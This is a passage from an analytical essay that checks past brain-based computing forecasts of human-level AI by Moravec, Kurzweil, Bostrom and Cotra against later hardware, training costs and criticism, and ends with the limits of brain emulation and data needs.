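| Moravec, 1998: supercomputer | 10^14 | About 2008 | Held: 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998: lower bound | 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | Held: 2005 |
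| Bostrom, 1998: upper bound | 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | Held: 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2001: supercomputer | 2 × 10^16 | 2010 | About three years late |
| Moravec, 1988: $1,000 computer | 10^13 | 2030 | Held, early |
| Moravec, 1998: home computer | 10^14 | Before 2030 | Reached for AI arithmetic only |
| Kurzweil, 2001: $1,000 computer | 2 × 10^16 | About 2023 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005: $1,000 computer | 10^16 | About 2020 | Missed |

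A cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech met Moravec's 1988 forecast. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 in 2005, reaching 2.6 × 10^14, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018. From Bostrom's starting point to Summit, the fastest machine doubled in speed about every 15 months, in the middle of his range.

Even so, forecasts made only a few years ahead could be wrong. In 2000 Bostrom noted that IBM expected Blue Gene to exceed 10^15 operations a second around 2005, and Kurzweil relied on the same plan. In 2005 the machine ran at about a quarter of that speed. China's Tianhe-2 passed Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 operations a second in 2013.

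His $1,000 forecast is a much clearer miss. Colossus 2 provides about 6 × 10^13 8-bit operations a second for each $1,000 of its cost, which is 1/330 of his 2001 target and 1/160 of the 2005 one. The cost includes buildings and cooling, so this somewhat understates what $1,000 of chips can do, and inflation since 2001 accounts for a factor of less than two, but neither comes close to closing the gap. Counting 8-bit operations is already generous to him, though fair, since he assumed cheap specialised circuits rather than general-purpose processors.

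The forecast missed because computing power per dollar grew too slowly. According to Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, a $1,600 Apple laptop in 1999 did a little over 500 million instructions a second, or about 300 million per $1,000. Reaching 6 × 10^13 per $1,000 in 2026 took 17 to 18 doublings, about one every 18 months. If the figure had doubled every year, it would have reached Kurzweil's estimate for the brain by about 2025.

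Kurzweil thought that even if an estimate of the brain's capacity were wrong by orders of magnitude, his dates would shift by only a few years. Son's transistor curve seemed to support the same conclusion, but the size of the shift depends on how fast the curve rises. With a doubling every 18 months, a 160- to 330-fold shortfall takes another 11 to 13 years to make up.

Moravec's forecast for home computers is harder to judge. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, launched in January 2025 at $999, does about 5.6 × 10^13 ordinary 32-bit operations a second and more than 10^14 of the 16-bit operations used in AI, by the company's specifications. That seems to meet his target of 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions a second) for the brain five years early, but it's doubtful that a graphics card counts, because the target was for a universal computer. Moravec distinguished a machine's speed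 at one task from its general speed. He credited Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with 3 million MIPS when playing chess but only a thousand at anything else. A graphics card is much more flexible than Deep Blue's chess chips but much less so than an ordinary processor, so I would leave the question open until 2030.

Moravec's forecast looks worst on memory. He assumed one byte per synapse, so matching a brain would take 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes, as well as 10^14 instructions a second. He noticed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction they could do in a second, and he expected the two to keep growing together. Bostrom made the same assumption, and concluded that memory was almost certainly no harder to build than a fast enough processor. An H100 has about 0.00008 bytes for each FLOP/s, about 12,500 times less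 than that ratio implies. A home computer with 32 gigabytes of fast memory has about a 3,000th of the memory Moravec thought was needed. Because memory has not kept pace with processing, the same cluster can match 200,000 brains in processing but only a few hundred at most in memory.

Moravec was also wrong about who would pay. In 1998 he doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human when millions of inexpensive people were available, so he expected AI research to wait until hardware was cheap. Instead, companies bought enormous amounts of hardware while it was still expensive. If a brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, as Kurzweil estimated, and we count 8-bit operations, Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 110,000 brains, at some $325,000 each. By that estimate, nobody can buy a brain's worth of computing for $1,000, but the companies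 training AI have had many times that capacity for years.

### What they said about software

None of the three thought that hardware would be enough by itself, though they disagreed about how hard the rest would be.

Moravec thought the software would follow the hardware fairly closely. He wrote in the abstract of his 1998 paper that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. As evidence, he pointed to the three decades from 1960 to 1990. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful in that time, but funding fell and researchers bought cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, roughly the level he assigned to an insect. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and programs began to recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

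His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had instead thought that existing computers were fast enough and only theory was missing. He joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer determined the pace of progress. He argued that if it was the median researcher's, one could speed up progress greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the others. The industry has since given supercomputers to a few researchers. Moravec also told his critics that intelligence needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as processing power, which is more than the slogan "software follows hardware" suggests.

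Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". His main plan for the software was to copy it from the brain. He expected scanners to improve exponentially and, by 2030, tiny robots in the blood vessels to map every relevant connection from inside. He also suggested, more briefly, that computers would learn to read with understanding in the 2010s and then work through all the world's literature. The second idea was closer to what happened. Today's language models learn from huge collections of text, and their developers did not need a map of the brain.

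Bostrom also expected researchers to learn from the brain, but by using its general principles rather than copying a particular brain. He thought neuroscientists might know enough about its learning rules and initial structure in about 15 years, by 2012, and called this "a wild guess". A neural network trained on graphics cards did set off the current boom in 2012 by winning a major image-recognition contest, but Bostrom was wrong about the reason. The network learned by backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Bostrom had said that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well. It now trains models with a trillion parameters, while neuroscientists still don't know the brain's learning rules well enough to do what he described.

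### Did the intelligence arrive on time?

The main forecast dates have not arrived yet. Kurzweil has predicted human-level intelligence by 2029 since his 1999 book, and he gives 2045 for the singularity, when technical change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow. Moravec compared human skills to a landscape that a flood is slowly covering. In 1998 the water had covered arithmetic and was covering chess, and he thought it would cover the highest peaks, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century, by about 2048. *Rise of the Robots* predicts that machines will start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

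Moravec's *Mind Children* allows about 50 years, until about 2038, for machines to surpass people in every important way. People sometimes credit him with forecasting human-level AI in 2028 because a heading in the book mentions human equivalence in 40 years, but that passage seems to be about the computing power of a personal computer. He therefore expected the abilities to arrive years after the hardware, and in his 1998 forecasts the gap was about two decades.

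Bostrom's abstract outlines a case for superintelligence within the first third of the century, or by 2033. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that he gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50% chance. His paper would therefore be a poor example of a failed prediction if superintelligence doesn't arrive by then.

Kurzweil forecast that computers would be able to simulate the entire human brain by 2025, according to a list of his dates printed in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine. By his own estimate, they had enough processing power, but nobody had built a working simulation of a human brain, so he was wrong about what they would be able to do. The same list gives 2030 as the year non-biological intelligence will match the range and subtlety of human intelligence. AI systems already outdo most people at many kinds of writing,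 programming and mathematics, so it would be rash to dismiss that date. Robots are much further behind in hand-eye coordination, which Moravec ranked among the last abilities that computers would match. He ranked conversation there too, but computers have matched people at it sooner than that ranking suggests.

The singularity date rests more directly on capacity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out the steps. By the early 2030s $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations a second, and the world spends about $10^12 a year on computing. Each year's new machines then add at least

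10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations a second,

which Kurzweil takes to be the capacity of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s the yearly addition is a billion times larger. All the AI chips sold through 2025 do about 4 × 10^22 8-bit operations a second, so yearly production would have to reach 2,500 times that cumulative total within a decade. His own figures for the period also disagree. The list in Computerwoche has $1,000 buying a thousand brains in 2030, or 10^19 calculations a second, which is 100 times more than the book's figure for the early 2030s. And the argument says nothing about why a billion times the capacity of all human brains should produce a singularity when the capacity of all human brains does not, or why the threshold isn't a thousand times.

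The stronger evidence against the capacity argument comes from the forecasts that came true. If a human-level mind required only 10^14 operations a second, the necessary machine, Blue Gene/L, existed in 2005. Bostrom recorded the milestone that October and added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Part of the delay was due to access, since Blue Gene/L did not belong to an AI laboratory. But a single H100 chip performs ten times that requirement, AI companies have had thousands of them since 2023, and whether any system yet counts as human-level is still in dispute. Either 10^14 was too low or the software took more than a decade longer than the hardware, and the dates alone are not enough to establish which.

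A third possibility, which Moravec partly recognised, is that training a program takes far more computing power than running it. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than the one in a robot, to do the training and then copy the results into every machine sold. Companies now train and distribute AI models in much the same way. By his own figures, the training would need a computer capable of 10^17 operations a second, but he based his date for matching the brain on when a home computer could run the finished program.

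## Can brain estimates date human-level AI once training is counted?

A computer that can run a model is usually far too slow to train it. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and does about two operations per parameter for each piece of text, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. Running it at three pieces a second, roughly human reading speed, takes about 10^12 FLOP/s. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion pieces of text. Each piece takes about three times as much computation in training, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter, so training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in total. A computer just fast enough to run GPT-3 at reading speed would have needed nearly 10,000 years to train it.

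Training GPT-3 would still have taken nearly ten years on a computer 1,000 times as powerful, the ratio Moravec allowed for. Training it in a month takes a computer about 100,000 times as powerful. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive therefore requires an estimate of the total FLOP for training, which is harder to derive from a brain than a rate in FLOP/s.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written when she was an analyst at Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, which here means roughly AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. People often quote her dates as forecasts of human-level AI, which isn't quite the same thing.

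Her method works like an algorithm:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using the algorithms of 2020.
2. Let that requirement fall as algorithms improve. She had it halve every two to three years, up to a limit.
3. Project how much computation money can buy each year, given the price of computing and the most that anyone would spend on one training run.
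4. Find the first year in which the affordable amount reaches the requirement.

She was very unsure about step 1, so she used a probability distribution instead of a single number. Step 4 therefore gives a probability for each year. *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

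The anchors are quantities from biology that she used in step 1. Three of her six hypotheses assume that a transformative model would be a neural network much like those of 2020, only larger. For these she used the formula

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points.

Cotra set the first term at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she thought 2020 designs were cruder than brains. A network of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and the number of data points needed grows almost in proportion to the parameters. She calls the seconds per data point the effective horizon, which is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Next-word predictions can be checked at once, but a model learning how to pick up a new profession might need months of experience for a single data point.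 Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Across that range, the training requirement rises from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP.

| Anchor | Basis | Training FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^24, raised to about 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's FLOP/s, with seconds or minutes per data point | About 10^31 | 20% |
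| Genome | Brain's FLOP/s, with one parameter per byte of the genome | About 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's FLOP/s, with hours or days per data point | Between 10^31 and 10^38 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's FLOP/s, with months or years per data point | About 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | About 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even 10^41 is too little. In that case, she assumed, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

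The genome anchor starts from the fact that evolution did not search through brains directly. It searched through genomes, which hold only about 750 million bytes. At one data point per parameter and about five years per data point, the formula gives roughly 10^33 FLOP. Cotra had a good argument against taking this literally. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, but its brain is far smaller. By the same arithmetic, a mouse-sized model that learned new video games in an hour would need

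10^11 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 data points = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP,

which cost a few million dollars in 2020. Researchers had tried to build systems that pick up games this quickly and had not managed it.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor's brain performed about 10^4 FLOP/s, roughly the same as a nematode's (a tiny worm). With 10^21 such animals alive at any time over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP.

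Most of the weight goes to hypotheses that use the brain's FLOP/s. In the neural-network hypotheses, a higher estimate of the brain's speed implies a bigger model, which needs more computation per second and more training data, so multiplying the estimate by ten multiplies the training requirement by about a hundred.

### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the simplest, and the only one that actual training runs have overtaken. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs

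10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 lifetimes of brain computation, and training its successor GPT-4.5 took more than 100 lifetimes. Colossus 2 could do a lifetime's computation in about 45 minutes at a third of its peak speed.

Neither model could do everything that a competent 32-year-old can, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the algorithms of the time. This counts against any forecast that treats that amount as sufficient by itself. It doesn't show that 10^15 FLOP/s is too low for the brain, because the brain may learn much more efficiently from the same amount of computation. If so, people might eventually find algorithms for which 10^24 FLOP is plenty. Whether training runs have exceeded a lifetime's computation also depends on the brain estimate. At 10^21 FLOP/s, a lifetime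 is 10^30 FLOP, thousands of times more than the estimated computation used to train GPT-4.5.

Cotra did not expect 10^24 to be enough. GPT-3 had already trained on about 100 lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects that a model has to learn. She raised the median to 1,000 times the anchor, a choice she described as somewhat arbitrary. Colossus 2 could do that much computation in about a month.

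She also argued that if AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP or a little more had been enough to train a transformative model, some rich company would probably have trained one already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and discounted everything up to 10^27, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. This argument was reasonable in 2020, when few companies had tried spending much on training, and it would be stronger now that several have.

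### Is the brain the right place to start?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He pointed out that nobody would forecast that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect it once computers can perform as many operations as the brain, because AI researchers will use different methods, and how much the brain consumes doesn't affect when they will discover those methods. The essay begins with Moravec's 1988 forecast, and he thought Cotra was repeating Moravec's mistake in a longer calculation.

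Yudkowsky expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did. According to *Biological Anchors*, he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. The review also paraphrases Open Philanthropy's defence that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have given a date around 2050. Yudkowsky was unimpressed by this stability, and expected somebody to publish a biological estimate of "30 years away" two years before human-level AI arrived.

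Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, agreed with most of the criticisms but still found the method useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, written for sceptics of Cotra's report, he argued that the anchors put rough limits on when human-level AI will arrive without predicting how it will be built. He reasoned that someone who could afford as much computation as evolution used would have a good chance of building it even with crude techniques, and that better techniques would only make it arrive sooner.

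This is a fair defence of an upper limit. Computation does causally influence AI, because more of it makes wasteful methods practical, whereas a supply of 20 watts makes nothing newly possible. But this doesn't justify 2052 as a best guess. If the anchors show only that human-level AI is likely by the time some enormous amount of computation is affordable, Yudkowsky's earlier date is compatible with them.

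In February 2026 Alexander looked back at the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and thought both sides had been partly right. Most progress since 2020 had come from bigger data centres and steady gains in efficiency, as Cotra assumed, with no change of methods as large as the one Yudkowsky seemed to predict. The closest was a jump in 2024, when developers began having models do much more computation on each answer, but Alexander considered this too small to upset Cotra's forecasting model. It still matters to the method because it shifts some computation from training to running, which the training requirement leaves out. Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first. Alexander thought this reasoning had held up well, even though those better methods had not appeared.

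David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quoted in *Open Thread 422*, raised a narrower objection. To judge how much worse an AI would be than a brain, Cotra had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. Dialysis machines, for instance, are less efficient than kidneys, while solar panels are more efficient than leaves. Such comparisons suggested that AI would be about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Schneider-Joseph noticed that most of these comparisons had little to do with algorithms in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

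Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this. It does make the method inconsistent. If someone had applied it in 2000 with the same adjustment and let the requirement halve every two to three years, by 2020 it would have been 100 to 1,000 times lower than the one Cotra started from. At the rate of growth she expected, however, that difference changes the date by only about four to five years. The algorithms of 2020 also affect another part of her model, since she based the amount of training data on how real networks' needs grow with their size. For the neural-network anchors, that probably matters more than the comparison with dialysis machines.

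### The growth rate

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objected that an elaborate model can depend almost entirely on one or two numbers. He thought Cotra's result came mainly from assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper in line with Moore's law. If that goes on long enough, even a rerun of evolution becomes affordable, and the anchors hardly matter. He added that her forecast for algorithms, the part she admitted spending the least time on, rested largely on one paper about image recognition. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* similarly objects that she put most of her effort into estimating the computing requirement for training, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little into prices, spending and algorithms.

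Alexander disagreed with Nostalgebraist about Moore's law, which he described as one of many background assumptions, but agreed about hidden dependence. The algorithms turned out to matter most.

Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a training run of 10^25 FLOP can do what used to take 3 × 10^25. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy used this measure to study how quickly AI might go from doing 20% of intellectual work to doing all of it. His best guess was that doing all of it takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20%. Unlike Cotra's model, his also included AI systems speeding up AI research. According to Alexander, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

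In 2025 John Crox checked the inputs against figures from Epoch AI. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it had grown by a factor of 10.7. They had been close on spending and the price of computing. Their largest error was in algorithms. They expected these to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimated a threefold improvement each year.

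Alexander describes the distance to be covered as twelve orders of magnitude, from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to around 10^35. At a constant rate of growth, the time needed is 12 divided by the logarithm of the yearly multiple:

at 3.6 times a year, 12 / log10 3.6 = 21.6 years;

at 10.7 times a year, 12 / log10 10.7 = 11.7 years.

Starting from 2020, that is the difference between about 2042 and 2032. Correcting only the input for algorithms would cut the first figure from about 22 years to about 13, so that input accounts for most of the ten-year gap.

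Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she assumed that growth would slow down. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* adds up her assumptions for the evolution anchor and gets a gain of about 10^13-fold over 30 years, an average of 2.7-fold a year. Much of it comes from a jump in spending on a single training run, from $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. Spending then rises about another thousandfold over the following 25 years, or roughly 32% a year.

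Spending hasn't slowed like that. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. These totals make 32% look low, although they aren't directly comparable with Cotra's figure for one training run because they include running models as well as training them.

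Alexander also wrote that the choice between horizons hardly matters over a distance of twelve orders of magnitude, but this seems wrong. The table uses the requirements above and constant growth from 2020.

| Requirement | Year at 3.6 times a year | Year at 10.7 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^27 (lifetime, as adjusted) | 2027 | 2024 |
| 10^31 (short horizon) | 2034 | 2028 |
| 10^35 (Alexander's twelve orders) | 2042 | 2032 |
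| 10^38 (long horizon) | 2047 | 2035 |
| 10^41 (evolution) | 2052 | 2037 |

At Cotra's growth rate, choosing a long horizon over a short one delays the date by about 13 years, which is more than correcting the growth rate moves it at twelve orders of magnitude. With faster growth, the choice still moves the date by seven years. The first row also adds to the evidence against the lifetime anchor. On the faster curve, effective compute passed 10^27 in 2024, but the world economy did not start growing at close to 30% a year.

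The rate of 10.7 is less certain than it looks. It combines growth of about 3.6 times a year in actual computation (the same number as Cotra's total by coincidence) with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. Researchers can estimate the first from chips and training times, but they have to infer the second by comparing models that reach the same level of ability with different amounts of computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the efficiency gain includes better data, which makes its usual name, "algorithmic progress", a bit misleading. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly gain of 16 to 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025, against about three times in older data. With actual computation growing 3.6 times a year, even the lower figure would cover twelve orders of magnitude in under seven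 years. But it describes how fast developers catch up with abilities already reached, and the same savings may not be available for reaching new ones.

Using other people's inputs moves the dates from Cotra's model in different directions. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept her training requirement but used predictions for hardware costs, spending and algorithms from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. This changed the model's dates substantially. Alexander approvingly quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research, who pointed out a related fault: Cotra's model was too confident because it treated key rates as fixed instead of uncertain. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the medians many forecasters held in 2026.

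### What the recalculation changed

According to Alexander, putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives human-level AI in 2030. The measured inputs account for only part of the shift to that date. In Crox's recalculation, faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to 2030, he also assumed that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he acknowledged was hard to support with evidence. He used it to estimate how much more training full automation would need, which cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

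That second change replaces an estimate derived from the brain with a guess about what machines can already do. It may well be an improvement, but the 2030 date then depends little on biology.

Alexander called a date in the 2050s no longer plausible and attributed the error to the model's inputs. People have been able to check those inputs, but nobody in 2026 can observe that a forecast for 2052 was wrong. If growth slows sharply, or the long-horizon requirement turns out to be right, the original median could still look reasonable. Alexander's own forecast is later than the recalculated model's. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 25% chance that this would take until after 2045.

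By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would automate nearly all AI research by the end of the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. By then she worked at METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans.

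Cotra's latest statements are more alarmed. METR reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, largely because of help from its own AI models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment in which Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones.) Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the threshold is the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

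The word "naively" is an important qualifier, and neither statement gives a new median year. She also asked for much more and better evidence, because Anthropic had redacted the most important data from METR's report. She was persuaded by how quickly models are improving on tests and at research. Her 2026 views don't rely on an estimate of the brain, which was the starting point for her 2020 forecast.

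### A forecast below 1%

Another biological estimate led to nearly the opposite conclusion. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for an Open Philanthropy contest. They put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, while the contest's judges put it at between 10% and 45%.

They set a high bar. By 2043, AI would have to be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labour, and be deployed at scale. They divided this into ten steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

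| Step | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Make AI learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Run it for under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Scale up chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
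| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

The lowest probability, 16%, is based partly on an estimate of the brain's computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain does 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, or 100,000 to a million times Carlsmith's median estimate. They allowed that AI might need 10,000 times more or less computation than the brain. They also expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years.

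The cost depends heavily on the brain estimate. Colossus 2 cost about $32,500 for each H100's worth of computing power. Over four years of constant use, that is just under a dollar an hour, before electricity. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the hardware is already far cheaper than $25 an hour. At 10^20 it costs over $90,000 an hour, and at 10^21 over $900,000. Raising Cotra's brain estimate from 10^15 to 10^20 would also make her dates later, because it raises the neural-network requirements by about ten orders of magnitude. Meeting that increase takes 18 years at her rate of growth and just under ten at the faster rate.

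But the brain estimate only partly explains why their answer is so low. If the third step were certain, the product would rise only to 2.5%. If the first three steps were all certain, meaning that cheap, fast-learning, human-level software definitely existed, the other seven would still bring the chance down to about 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier successes into account, but ten factors magnify a small, consistent bias. The typical step in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain has a probability of about 58%. If it were 80%, the product would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%. They recognised that any product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low. They defended theirs by saying that they had assumed much faster construction of chip factories in a world on the way to AGI, and had kept the steps general enough to cover different routes.

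That defence works better for some steps than for others. Learning faster than people may not be necessary, because a system that took 20 years' worth of experience to master a job could then be copied, and every copy would know the job. The robot and chip steps also depend on the first steps more than the table suggests. An AI that could cheaply do all the intellectual work of engineers would presumably help to design both. The authors say they allowed for this, but 60% for robots seems low for a world that already has such an AI.

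With about 17 years left, several steps look different than they did in 2023. AI has advanced a long way on the first step but still can't do nearly all work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that its progress at OpenAI fell well behind the influential forecasts between June and October 2026. On the second step, AI already trains on many lifetimes of text in months, but that is different from learning a job by doing it. Robots still lag far behind.

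Chips have done better than a 46% chance might suggest. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. None of the possible derailments had stopped that growth by autumn 2026, though any could still happen before 2043. Whether there are nearly enough chips depends again on how much computing the brain does. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, all the chips sold through 2025 could do the processing of only 20 to 200 people, instead of 20 million.

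## Does hardware on the brain's scale bring human abilities?

Many academics accept the figures for chips and data centres but still doubt that superintelligence is near. They point out that nobody fully understands even very small brains, that machines need far more data than people do, and that intelligence may not be a single quantity that a machine could have more of. One group claims to have proved that no practical method can learn to behave like a person.

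By late 2026, people could check several of these doubts against what AI systems do. If a language model does something that sceptics thought language models couldn't do, the sceptics were wrong about that, regardless of how many FLOP/s the brain performs. But such a result gives little support to the argument from capacity, because it doesn't show that the amount of hardware produced the ability.

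### The worm that nobody has emulated

The millimetre-long roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons by the usual count and about 5,000 chemical synapses. White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after a 15-year project that traced neurons by hand through electron-microscope images. A home computer has enough memory and speed to simulate a network of that size, but nobody has emulated the worm.

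*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory.

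The worm's wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not what each one does with the signals it receives. Researchers have electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels (the pores that control a neuron's voltage), so modellers fill in the rest from other species. Nobody has recorded more than about half of the neurons at once. Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm has over 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides, and no simulation includes them. Up to half of the synaptic connections also differ from one worm to another.

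The best models reproduce small parts of the worm's behaviour. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles. It feeds sensory signals back to the neurons, so the simulated worm can zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Only five of its neurons have been checked against recordings from single cells. Simeon and colleagues instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

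The same problem arises on a larger scale with the mouse brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulating one with simplified neurons takes about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. One current accelerator is fast enough but has at most 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take four to seven accelerators, a small amount of hardware by 2026 standards. But researchers lack the data. The largest piece of mouse brain they have mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole.

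In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated an entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model had about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions. It divided each neuron into many compartments to capture how signals travel along its branches, and took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The simulation reproduces electrical activity spreading through realistic cells. It can't learn, because its synapses don't change with experience, and it lacks detailed sensory input, so it doesn't do anything that a mouse does. Other groups have simulated much simpler neurons at close to the scale of a human brain, to test whether the hardware could run them. None of these simulations showed human abilities, which is a direct counterexample to the idea that scale alone is enough.

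The best reply is that AI companies aren't trying to copy a brain. The failure to emulate a worm is a serious problem for a forecast like Kurzweil's, which relied mainly on brain scans for the software, but it matters much less to a company that trains language models. Progress on brain emulation has also been slow partly because few people work on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide do so directly.

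### How much data a person needs

By the usual estimates, children hear roughly two to seven million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Kimi K2, the open model with a trillion parameters, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At about three quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 12 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the child has heard.

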